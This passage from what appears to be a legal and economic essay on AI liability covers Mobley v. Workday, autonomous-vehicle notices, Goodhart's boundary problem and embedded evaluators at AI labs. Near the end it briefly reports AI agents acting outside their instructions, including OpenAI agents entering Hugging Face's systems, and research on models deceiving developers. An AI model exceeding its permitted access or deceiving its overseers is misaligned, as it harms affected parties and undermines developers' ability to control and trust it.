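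The Act's reach over general-purpose chatbots is less clear. Its broad definition of therapy covers services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, which could include a long conversation about panic attacks. But the Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would say that it offers no therapy. As with the wellness exclusion in device law, much depends on what the company claims. A general assistant could legally talk to a woman in Chicago about her panic attacks every night, even though her therapist would break the law by assigning the same model to do so between appointments.

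## Which actors are left without duties and which carry duties they cannot meet

Ruth, a retired teacher in Ohio, pays a small software company $10 a month for a general-purpose assistant, which the company built on a model it rents from a large developer. One evening she describes pressure in her chest, and the assistant tells her it is probably indigestion. She asks about moving her pension savings, and it recommends selling her current investments and buying a specific fund. She asks whether the man next door has ever been in trouble with the police, and it falsely tells her that he was convicted of burglary. Then she has it call her landlord's mobile phone, in a synthetic voice, to tell him about the conviction.

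One model wrote all four answers, but a different body of law applies to each. The table covers US law and leaves out general rules, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, which apply to both companies in all four cases.

| Request | Developer | Software company | Carrier | Licensed professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | No device duties; may have to pay if she is injured and a court finds the design defective | The same, as long as it claims no medical purpose | No duty about the answer | A doctor would owe proper care, but none is involved |
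| Pension | Probably no adviser's duties | Arguably an adviser's duties, though the SEC has not said so | No duty about the answer | An adviser would owe a fiduciary duty, but none is involved |
| Neighbour | May be liable for the falsehood if it was at fault | The same | No duty about the answer | None involved |
| Phone call | Almost certainly none | Needs the landlord's consent if it counts as the maker of the call | Must verify the calling number | None involved |

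The strictest duties in the table fall on people, such as doctors, who took no part in Ruth's case. If a doctor had told her over the phone that she had indigestion, she could sue for malpractice and complain to a licensing board. The doctor's duties don't pass to the software company just because its product did the doctor's work. The Mills Review was concerned about a similar gap in Britain.

The software company has the opposite problem. The neighbour will probably complain to it because its name is on the product. Once he does, the company knows about the falsehood and is in a worse legal position if the assistant repeats it, but it can't retrain a model it rents. It can filter out his name or pass the complaint to the developer, which could do more but has not heard of him.

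The duty about the phone call suits the software company much better, because the company decides whether the assistant can dial numbers at all. Osmond and Jego reason similarly about data. When an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, they blame whoever failed to restrict its access.

Suppose a clinic gives the same assistant to its triage nurses, who are licensed professionals and answer for the advice. They can compare each answer with what they know about the patient. But they can't find out how often the model mistakes a heart attack for indigestion across thousands of patients, which the developer could test.

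### Calabresi's test

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between such parties. He argued that accident law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It should therefore generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

Suppose an AI model has 500 deployers and, without precautions, would cause an expected $10 million of harm a year. The developer could prevent 80% of the harm with a change that costs $2 million. Alternatively, each deployer could spend $20,000 on checks, which together would prevent 30%.

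| Who has to act | Cost of prevention | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| The developer | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| All 500 deployers | $10 million | $7 million | $17 million |

The developer should have the duty. Giving it to the deployers would be worse than having no duty at all, because they would spend $10 million on checks to prevent $3 million of harm. Giving it to both would not help either. After the developer's change, only $2 million of harm remains. If the deployers' checks stop 30% of that, they save $600,000, so they are worth doing only if they cost each deployer less than $1,200.

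The result depends on the developer knowing what to fix. Suppose that all the harm comes from 25 hospitals that use the model to sort emergency patients, while the other 475 deployers use it for letters and invoices, and that the developer can't tell them apart. It can only make a general change, which still costs $2 million but now prevents just 10% of the harm. The total is then $11 million, so the developer's duty wastes money. The 25 hospitals, however, can achieve the 30% reduction themselves for $500,000, which lowers the total to $7.5 million.

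It would be cheaper still for each hospital to spend $1,000 telling the developer how it uses the model. If the developer could then make the change that prevents 80%, the total would be about $4 million. The best duty for a deployer may therefore be to pass on what it knows. The EU's AI Act mostly requires information to go the other way, from developers to the firms that build on their models.

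Nobody has figures like these for a real model. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that a court need not do the sum itself. It can ask which party is better placed to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it and to act on the answer, and make that party pay for the harm. A developer that has to pay will look for the $2 million change without a judge telling it to. But a court can still pick the wrong party, and the test takes no account of fairness. If the cheapest way to avoid harm from bad medical answers were for patients to ignore them, Ruth would bear the loss under this test.

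The test supports the duty that the FCC enforced against Lingo Telecom, because a phone company can cheaply check whether a customer has the right to use a number. It may also explain why a court might want to hold a software vendor liable even if no statute mentions it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California but did not sue any of the employers.

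Federal laws against discrimination at work bind employers and employment agencies. Workday said it was neither because it only sold software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and the plaintiff, Mobley, had found the jobs himself. But the three statutes he relied on, which cover race, age and disability, define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

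At the hearing, Lin had described a vendor that sells a screening tool to employers who don't know it rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that no one could sue such an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what the tool was doing. Lin concluded that, unless the vendor counted as an agent, apparently no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. An outside recruiter who rejected applicants because of their race would be liable, so an employer should not be able to avoid the law by buying a program that does the same.

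Not every vendor is an agent under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker had no part in the decision. Workday's software, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others, according to Mobley.

Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. These concern practices that exclude a protected group at a higher rate, regardless of intent.

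Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling and examines its limits. He thinks it will survive the January 2025 withdrawal of federal guidance on AI hiring, because it relies on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent" and not on a regulator's view. He would decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much weight its software has in the hiring decision. Under this test, if recruiters almost never override the software's recommendations, the vendor is an agent even though a human formally decides. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

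Control is the weakest part of the theory. An agent in the ordinary legal sense acts subject to the control of the person it works for, but most employers can't see how Workday ranks applicants. Lin even used the customers' lack of tight control as a reason to make Workday liable separately. Chang answers that an employer keeps the right to control the work, since it can switch features off, audit the results, overrule them or end the contract. That is a fair reading of the authorities he cites, but customers have much the same powers over many suppliers that nobody would call agents, so the argument rests mainly on the employer having handed over the decision.

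### The case since 2024

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) preliminarily approved the age claim as a collective action, which lets people with the same complaint choose to join one suit. Lin reasoned that the applicants shared a grievance over the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. That July she extended the action to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

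Workday then argued in January 2026, according to HR Dive, that the disparate impact rule in the age statute does not protect job applicants. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Lin disagreed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the ruling).

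She had widened the case in June. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she let people outside California sue under the state's discrimination law over jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as gaps in work history as stand-ins for disability. Workday says its technology considers only qualifications and it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

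No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which the company asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination collective and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

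Workday argues that a court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, because its customers choose which features to turn on and how to set them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective action. If that is right, the action is at risk. A weaker argument is that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most applications for most jobs end that way, so the test should be whether the rates differ by age.

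Calabresi's test supports giving duties to both Workday and the employers that use its software. The company says more than 11,500 organisations use the software, so it could look for patterns that an employer with forty applicants would never detect. That is a good reason to give it a duty to test. But the employers know the job and choose the settings, which is a reason to keep duties on them too, as agent liability does. Testing for age bias requires knowing applicants' ages. According to Bot Mutiny, the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday does not include ages, and their own expert did not analyse age.

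### A U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for making an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. According to Newsday, a sergeant explained that officers could leave a parking ticket on an empty car but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The police told Waymo about the "glitch" and let the car go.

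The rule about U-turns still existed, but with no driver in the car, no one had the duty to follow it. The gap was partly practical. California's Vehicle Code already treated whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage" as the operator of an autonomous car with an empty driver's seat, which arguably describes Waymo. But police write traffic tickets for a person who can sign a promise to appear in court.

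The legislature had already passed AB 1777 in 2024, a year before the stop, creating a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The new section could not take effect until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued regulations, which it did only in April 2026. Police have been able to issue notices since 1 July. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the purpose was "to address the gap in how moving violations are handled".

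Under FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, an officer who sees an autonomous car break a traffic rule writes a notice recording the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The section sets no fine, though newspapers called these notices tickets. The notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened.

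"Manufacturer" here includes a company that fits autonomous technology to someone else's car, so the notice goes to Waymo, not Jaguar, which built many of Waymo's taxis. This rule is simpler than the EU's rule for firms that modify AI models, which depends on how much computing power the firms use.

The penalties come from the DMV, which issues the permits that driverless fleets need. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the agency can now restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates. The agency can also send manufacturers "Preliminary Information Notices", according to Covington (2026). For emergencies, the rules require companies to answer calls from firefighters and police within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars to leave an area within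 two minutes when local officials close it.

This suits a driverless fleet better than a fine would. A fine of a few hundred dollars gives a human driver a reason to be careful next time, but it is too small to matter much to a company of Waymo's size. Every Waymo taxi runs the same software, so if one car makes an illegal turn at a junction, hundreds of others might do the same. Waymo can correct them all with one update, and a regulator that collects the notices can check whether it has.

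The arrangement still depends on an officer seeing the violation. The DMV can also decide what to do with the notices. Neither the statute nor the agency's announcement specifies how many illegal turns would lead to a restriction, whereas human drivers in California know roughly how many points would lose them their licences.

### Whether contracts can move the duty

Some economists would say that it hardly matters where the law puts a duty, because companies can move it by contract. The argument goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which showed that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes responsible.

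Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the law makes the 500 deployers pay for the $10 million of harm, or $20,000 each. The developer's change would save each deployer $16,000 and cost the developer $4,000 per customer. Both sides gain at any price between those two figures, so the developer should make the change and charge for it, even though the law put the duty on the wrong party.

Companies do make such bargains. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers, which are promises by one side to cover the other's legal losses. These promises matter in discrimination cases because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under the main employment discrimination statute has no automatic right to make others share the cost. A contract between a large hospital group and a large developer, both with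 lawyers, may well divide the risk better than a statute would.

Most deployers have little bargaining power with the developer. A nine-person firm that rents a model must accept the developer's standard terms or go without it, and those terms may put the risk back on the firm. Even customers with some bargaining power have a reason to wait. If a developer has 500 customers, one change to the model protects all of them, so each would like the others to pay for it.

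The bargain also requires the deployers to know how large the danger is. If each believes its expected loss is $2,000 when it is really $20,000, each will value the change at only $1,600, and none will pay its $4,000 cost. The developer may know the true figure but has no reason to correct them. A rule requiring developers to disclose test results would help, though a small firm might struggle to understand the results.

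An indemnity is also limited because it promises a clinic compensation without enabling it to inspect the model. If the company that made the promise goes bankrupt, the clinic bears the loss. A company also usually can't transfer a regulatory duty by contract. A bank that buys a faulty AI system may recover its losses from the seller, but it still has to answer to its regulator.

The objection is weakest when the injured person is not a party to the contract. Ruth's neighbour never agreed to anything with the software company or the developer, and Mobley had no say in what Workday promised the employers. Job applicants often don't know that an employer uses AI to screen them, which Claims Journal gives as one possible reason there have been so few lawsuits. If the law makes neither company pay for harm to such people, the companies have no loss to divide, so a contract between them will not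 mention that harm.

Chang takes this into account in his argument about indemnities, because he would let contracts operate only after the law has made someone liable to the applicant. Workday and an employer could then agree on which of them ultimately pays, but Mobley could still sue Workday whatever they agreed.

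## How the perimeter changes where safety work is done

Companies can bargain over who pays for a duty. They can also change a product, or their claims about it, so that the duty never applies. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this in banking and called it the boundary problem.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that regulation tends to push business beyond its own reach if it is effective. The argument has three premises:

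1. Effective regulation stops firms from doing something profitable, so it puts them at a disadvantage.
2. Firms just outside the boundary sell a close substitute and don't have that disadvantage.
3. Customers and investors can switch to the substitute when it offers better terms.

Business therefore moves to the unregulated firms, even if everyone obeys the law. For example, American rules once capped the interest that banks could pay on savings accounts at a little over 5%. When market rates rose above 10% around 1980, savers moved billions of dollars into money market funds, which were not banks and had no cap.

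Goodhart accepts that critics will always say a regulatory boundary causes unfair competition and inefficiency, and he thinks they are partly right. In *Border Problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) add that borders between countries cause similar problems because the law differs on each side.

Whether AI companies would change a product to avoid a legal requirement depends on the law. Getting a medical device approved is expensive, but telling users they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing, so few companies would change a product to avoid that requirement.

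The second premise holds better for AI than for banking. A money market fund lacked the deposit insurance of a bank account, but an approved health chatbot and an unapproved one can run on the same model and give the same answers. To avoid regulation, the maker may only have to change its claims about the product. This doesn't work where a duty depends on something other than those claims. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, for example, depend partly on training compute, so a developer could escape them only by training a smaller model or giving up European customers.

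The third premise holds for some customers. A hospital or an insurer may insist on an authorised product, which gives the maker a reason to stay inside the perimeter. But consumers often don't know whether the product they are using is authorised, as the FCA's survey of young investors showed.

Goodhart's conclusion is about where business goes. It implies less safety work only if companies also test less when the law doesn't require it, which is a separate question.

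### A claim or a disclaimer

Suppose a start-up has built a chatbot for anxious people. The company can claim that the chatbot treats anxiety disorders, which makes it a medical device, or say that the chatbot only helps people manage stress and rely on the wellness exclusion. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Claims to treat anxiety disorders | Disclaims treatment |
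|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Approval and compliance | 5.0 | 0 |
| Voluntary tests | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected cost of lawsuits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The treatment claim earns more because insurers will pay for the product, but the disclaimer is still more profitable by $1.7 million. Suppose that $2 million of the compliance cost pays for clinical testing. If the company uses the disclaimer, it spends only $300,000 on tests, and it spends that much because lawsuits would cost it an expected $1 million without them.

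A regulator could bring the company back inside the perimeter by reducing the cost of approval below $3.3 million. If it did so by cutting paperwork, the clinical tests would remain. Lawsuits could have the same effect if they added more than $1.7 million to the cost of staying outside. If free general-purpose chatbots took $6 million of revenue from whichever version the company sold, it would lose money and close the product.

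A perimeter can change where safety work happens in four ways. A company may use a disclaimer, withdraw a product, pass duties to its customers by contract, or concentrate its tests at the stage the law covers.

### Wording a product out of scope

Earkick is an app whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, describes how its makers embraced the word "therapist" after users began using it, then dropped therapy and medical terms in September 2025, after several states had passed laws on AI therapy. They began calling the panda a "chatbot for self care", but changing a chatbot's description does not make it safer for a suicidal user.

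OpenAI reworded its usage policies on 29 October 2025. The new version forbids people to use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. Its earlier policy had contained a similar rule. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health.

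The rule applies to the service's users, so on a literal reading, a man who asks ChatGPT about his chest pain with no doctor present may be the one breaking it. The wording could still help OpenAI argue that it does not intend ChatGPT to replace a doctor.

Medical disclaimers became rare in AI models' outputs between 2022 and 2025, although one might expect more of them if companies relied on disclaimers to stay out of scope. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays, 500 skin images and 500 medical questions, and searched the outputs for disclaimer phrases. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 among language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 among models that interpret images. By 2025,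 most models showed no disclaimers.

One explanation is that a disclaimer in the terms of service provides most of the legal protection, so a company loses little by removing disclaimers from the answers. The study measured the decline but not its cause. Developers may have removed the warnings because users found them tiresome, or because the answers had improved. A search for particular phrases can also miss warnings that are worded differently. For the man with chest pain, advice to call an ambulance matters far more than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor.

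### Withdrawing the product

Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017, led people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Its maker, Woebot Health, closed the app on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025). STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports that she also thought AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

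The problem with this explanation is that the app was already on sale without FDA approval. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) calls it a nonprescription tool. The company told customers in small print, which appears in Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*, that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved its versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers.

The FDA's requirements mattered more for other products. In 2021 the agency gave WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval. In slides for the National Academies, Woebot Health listed versions for postpartum mood and for anxiety as investigational devices. Darcy's explanation makes most sense if the company needed an approved product to earn enough money.

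The closure may also have commercial explanations. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, describes it as a move away from consumers towards insurers, health care providers and employers. IntuitionLabs is a weak source, but many health start-ups have made the same move. Competition is another possible reason. Woebot mostly gave replies its staff had written in advance, and by 2025 anyone could have a much freer conversation with a general-purpose chatbot at no cost.

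Approval may have been too expensive for Woebot, and free chatbots outside device law may also have been taking its users. If so, its closure would be a good example of Goodhart's boundary problem, but showing that would require the company's accounts and some evidence of where its users went.

Joe Braidwood, co-founder of another therapy app, Yara AI, gave a different reason for closing it. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that he decided the app was too dangerous. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes him on what happens when someone in crisis reaches out: "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." Illinois had banned unlicensed AI therapy three months earlier, so legal risk may have played a part. But if his explanation is right, closing the app was itself a safety measure.

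### Passing duties to customers

OpenAI's rule on licensed advice also passes work to customers by contract. A clinic that builds a service on OpenAI's model has to find the licensed professional itself. The clinic may find one easily, but it can't inspect how OpenAI trained the model.

British financial firms have much the same problem. In April 2026 the FCA published what it had learned from around 140 firms the year before. The firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's AI fitted their own risk rules, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

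On 19 October the FCA followed this with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) says they cover three subjects: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning the ability to keep services running when something fails. The regulator warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, 2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* say that more than 200 companies have failings, and they expect enforcement.

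That number needs some caution because the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples from meetings with industry, supervision and the regulator's own AI testing programmes. These examples can show that weak controls exist, but not how common they are or whether unregulated companies do any better. They do show that a firm inside the perimeter can still do its safety work badly.

British law has a partial remedy for the supplier problem. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", and regulators can then supervise the services it provides to financial firms. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted in May 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, although financial firms increasingly depended on a few cloud and AI companies.

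### Testing when the law looks

When the law requires a product to be examined only at one moment, its maker has a reason to concentrate on that moment. Volkswagen cheated by programming about eleven million diesel cars to run their emission controls fully only when the software detected a laboratory test. An honest company can also spend so much of its testing budget before approval that it has little left for the years afterwards.

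AI testing has been concentrated around release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators often used to get only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. It adds that such tests could not have caught the summer's incident, in which OpenAI's agents entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

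The law probably did not cause this pattern. American developers tested their models before release when no statute required it, probably because customers and journalists start paying attention at release. The EU's market trigger could reinforce the habit, although the Commission says duties on the most advanced models last throughout a model's life.

According to Freshfields, the Mills Review similarly urges financial firms to move from checking a model at deployment towards monitoring it live, partly because AI models may update continuously.

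### Safety work that no perimeter required

Companies do some safety work that the law does not require. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to something like letting outsiders examine unreleased models and publish criticism. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which both companies have signed, calls for independent outside evaluation, but no law required them to let evaluators work in their offices.

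Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic said it arranged this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

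A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of each organization's agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
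| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| What the company can keep out | Information in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
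| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but it approves which Transluce employees take part. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because outsiders know least about those models. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will get the full findings.

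In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but notes that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

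The terms of outside evaluation have still improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before it was published. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

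Voluntary access also has limits that a legal power would not. In a separate report, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in the report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted version, on the grounds that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

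### Reputation, lawsuits and expected regulation

Reputation explains much of this. The agreements followed months of news about AI agents acting outside their instructions, and Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. A company that refused outside evaluators after its main rival had accepted them would look as if it had something to hide.

Lawsuits explain less, because the suits against chatbot companies are mostly about conversations with vulnerable users, whereas these evaluators mainly study whether models work against their developers. A critical report could even give future plaintiffs evidence. Lawsuits better explain safety features aimed at consumers, such as the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued.

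Expected regulation probably also mattered, because companies that set up embedded evaluation early have a better chance of shaping the law that follows. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR met a congressional committee on 15 September to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The European Commission was already asking both companies about their agents. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

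The same incidents damaged the companies' reputations and made new laws more likely, so we can't separate these two causes by their timing. The timing also doesn't rule out that the companies' leaders were worried about their models. But if expected regulation was an important cause, the embedded evaluators are weaker evidence against Goodhart than they seem, because companies can respond to a perimeter before it exists.

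Funding and standards for embedded evaluation are still uncertain. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or companies ignore their findings.

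### Whether any study isolates the effect

In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect of a regulatory perimeter in finance. The market share of American mortgage lenders that are not banks nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The economists attributed roughly 60% of that growth to heavier regulation of banks and roughly 30% to better technology. Their estimate does not cover how carefully anyone checked the loans.

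None of the evidence on AI isolates the effect in this way. Woebot is one company with several possible reasons for closing, Sharma and colleagues did not test legal causes, and the FCA's examples include no unregulated firms for comparison.

A better study would compare similar products on either side of a legal line. The FDA moved such a line in January 2026, when it began to treat some blood pressure wearables as wellness products. Researchers could count the accuracy tests that makers of these wearables ran before and after the change, and compare the numbers with those for devices whose status stayed the same. They could also compare recruitment tools launched just before and just after the EU's December 2027 deadline for high-risk systems.

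## Whether to stretch old categories or write new ones

A legislature that finds a duty in the wrong place can leave the courts to stretch the old category, or it can write a new one itself. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes the choice of wording as a spectrum from narrow to broad. A city could ban AK-47s from a park, or guns, or weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. The narrowest ban is clear but doesn't cover other rifles. The broadest would cover weapons nobody has invented yet, but a park keeper would have to decide whether it also covers sports such as cricket.

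How broadly a rule is worded also determines who decides the hard cases. If the rule is narrow, the legislature has to keep deciding them, though it can delegate, as Britain did when it let ministers change the scope of the Online Safety Act by regulation. If the rule is broad, judges, regulators and the companies themselves decide. Airbnb, for instance, invoked Section 230, a law meant to protect online speech, to challenge local limits on short-term lets.

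Both kinds of rule can go out of date. Some American lift regulations still provide for an operator in every lift. Rules that make lorries stop so the driver can sleep are broader, but they make no sense for a driverless lorry.

### General law is enough

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject was like "the law of the horse". He took the phrase from a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no such course. People buy horses, race them and get kicked by them, but he argued that a student learns more about the law on such injuries from a general course on torts.

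Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, argues that lawyers' predictions about technology are very likely to be false, so a law tailored to a technology will probably fit it badly. Courts had not even settled when a researcher could photocopy a journal article. If nobody knows the best rule, he argues, lawmakers should define clearly who owns what and let people bargain. They may also get the first allocation of rights wrong, so they should choose one that is easy to reverse. He would give authors control over online distribution, because an author who prefers free distribution can allow it. If the law instead gave that right to the public, authors could hardly get it back by contract from everyone on the internet.

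Gregory Dickinson updates the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*, but he trusts legislatures less. He argues that they can't collect the scattered, changing information they would need to regulate AI well, and that the largest companies are the best organised to influence a new statute and the most able to comply with it. For example, after Mississippi required social networks to check ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Revising rules is also so slow that agencies often stop trying. Dickinson accepts some legal change if it is "rare, modest, and general".

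Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who attended Easterbrook's talk, objected that an old rule may depend on a fact that stops being true when technology changes. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) gives the example of a shop that sells pornography. The shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse the sale. A website in the 1990s received only a request for a page, which did not show the customer's age, so the same ban protected children much less online. Lessig argues that law, social norms, prices and the physical world all constrain what people do, and that software takes the place of the physical world online. So even if a legislature leaves its laws unchanged, programmers can change how much those laws protect people.

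The same thing has happened to the rules on financial advice. They worked by licensing people and firms at a time when only a person could make a personal recommendation.

Easterbrook's side can answer that Lessig has shown a need for better general laws, on privacy for example, but not for a law of cyberspace. There is also good precedent for leaving such problems to judges. The common law once gave a landowner the air above his land "up to the heavens", which made flying over it a trespass. Crootof and Ard recount that American courts set that rule aside, and that a Minnesota court in 1923 attributed it to "an age of primitive industrial development".

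General law has categories too, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Negligence mostly avoids that question, since anyone can owe a duty of reasonable care, but it is hard to prove. Mark Walters lost partly because he could not show what a reasonable AI company would have done differently.

### The same rule for the same activity

On one view, the law should regulate the activity, since the activity causes the harm. A saver who follows a bad recommendation loses the same money whether a person or a chatbot made it. A rule that binds only licensed firms also drives customers to unlicensed ones, which is Goodhart's boundary problem. Definitions of a technology also go out of date quickly. Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, legal scholars cited by Crootof and Ard, found "robot" so hard to define that they advised lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Copyright law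 already does this when it restricts copying by any method "now known or later developed".

But the old laws rarely regulated an activity regardless of who performed it. A neighbour can recommend a fund without a licence because the law was aimed at people who gave advice for a living. Many of the duties it gave them only make sense for people, since a model can't face a disciplinary hearing or lose its livelihood. Illinois did apply one rule to therapy whoever performs it, and because only a human can hold the licence, the result was a ban on AI therapists.

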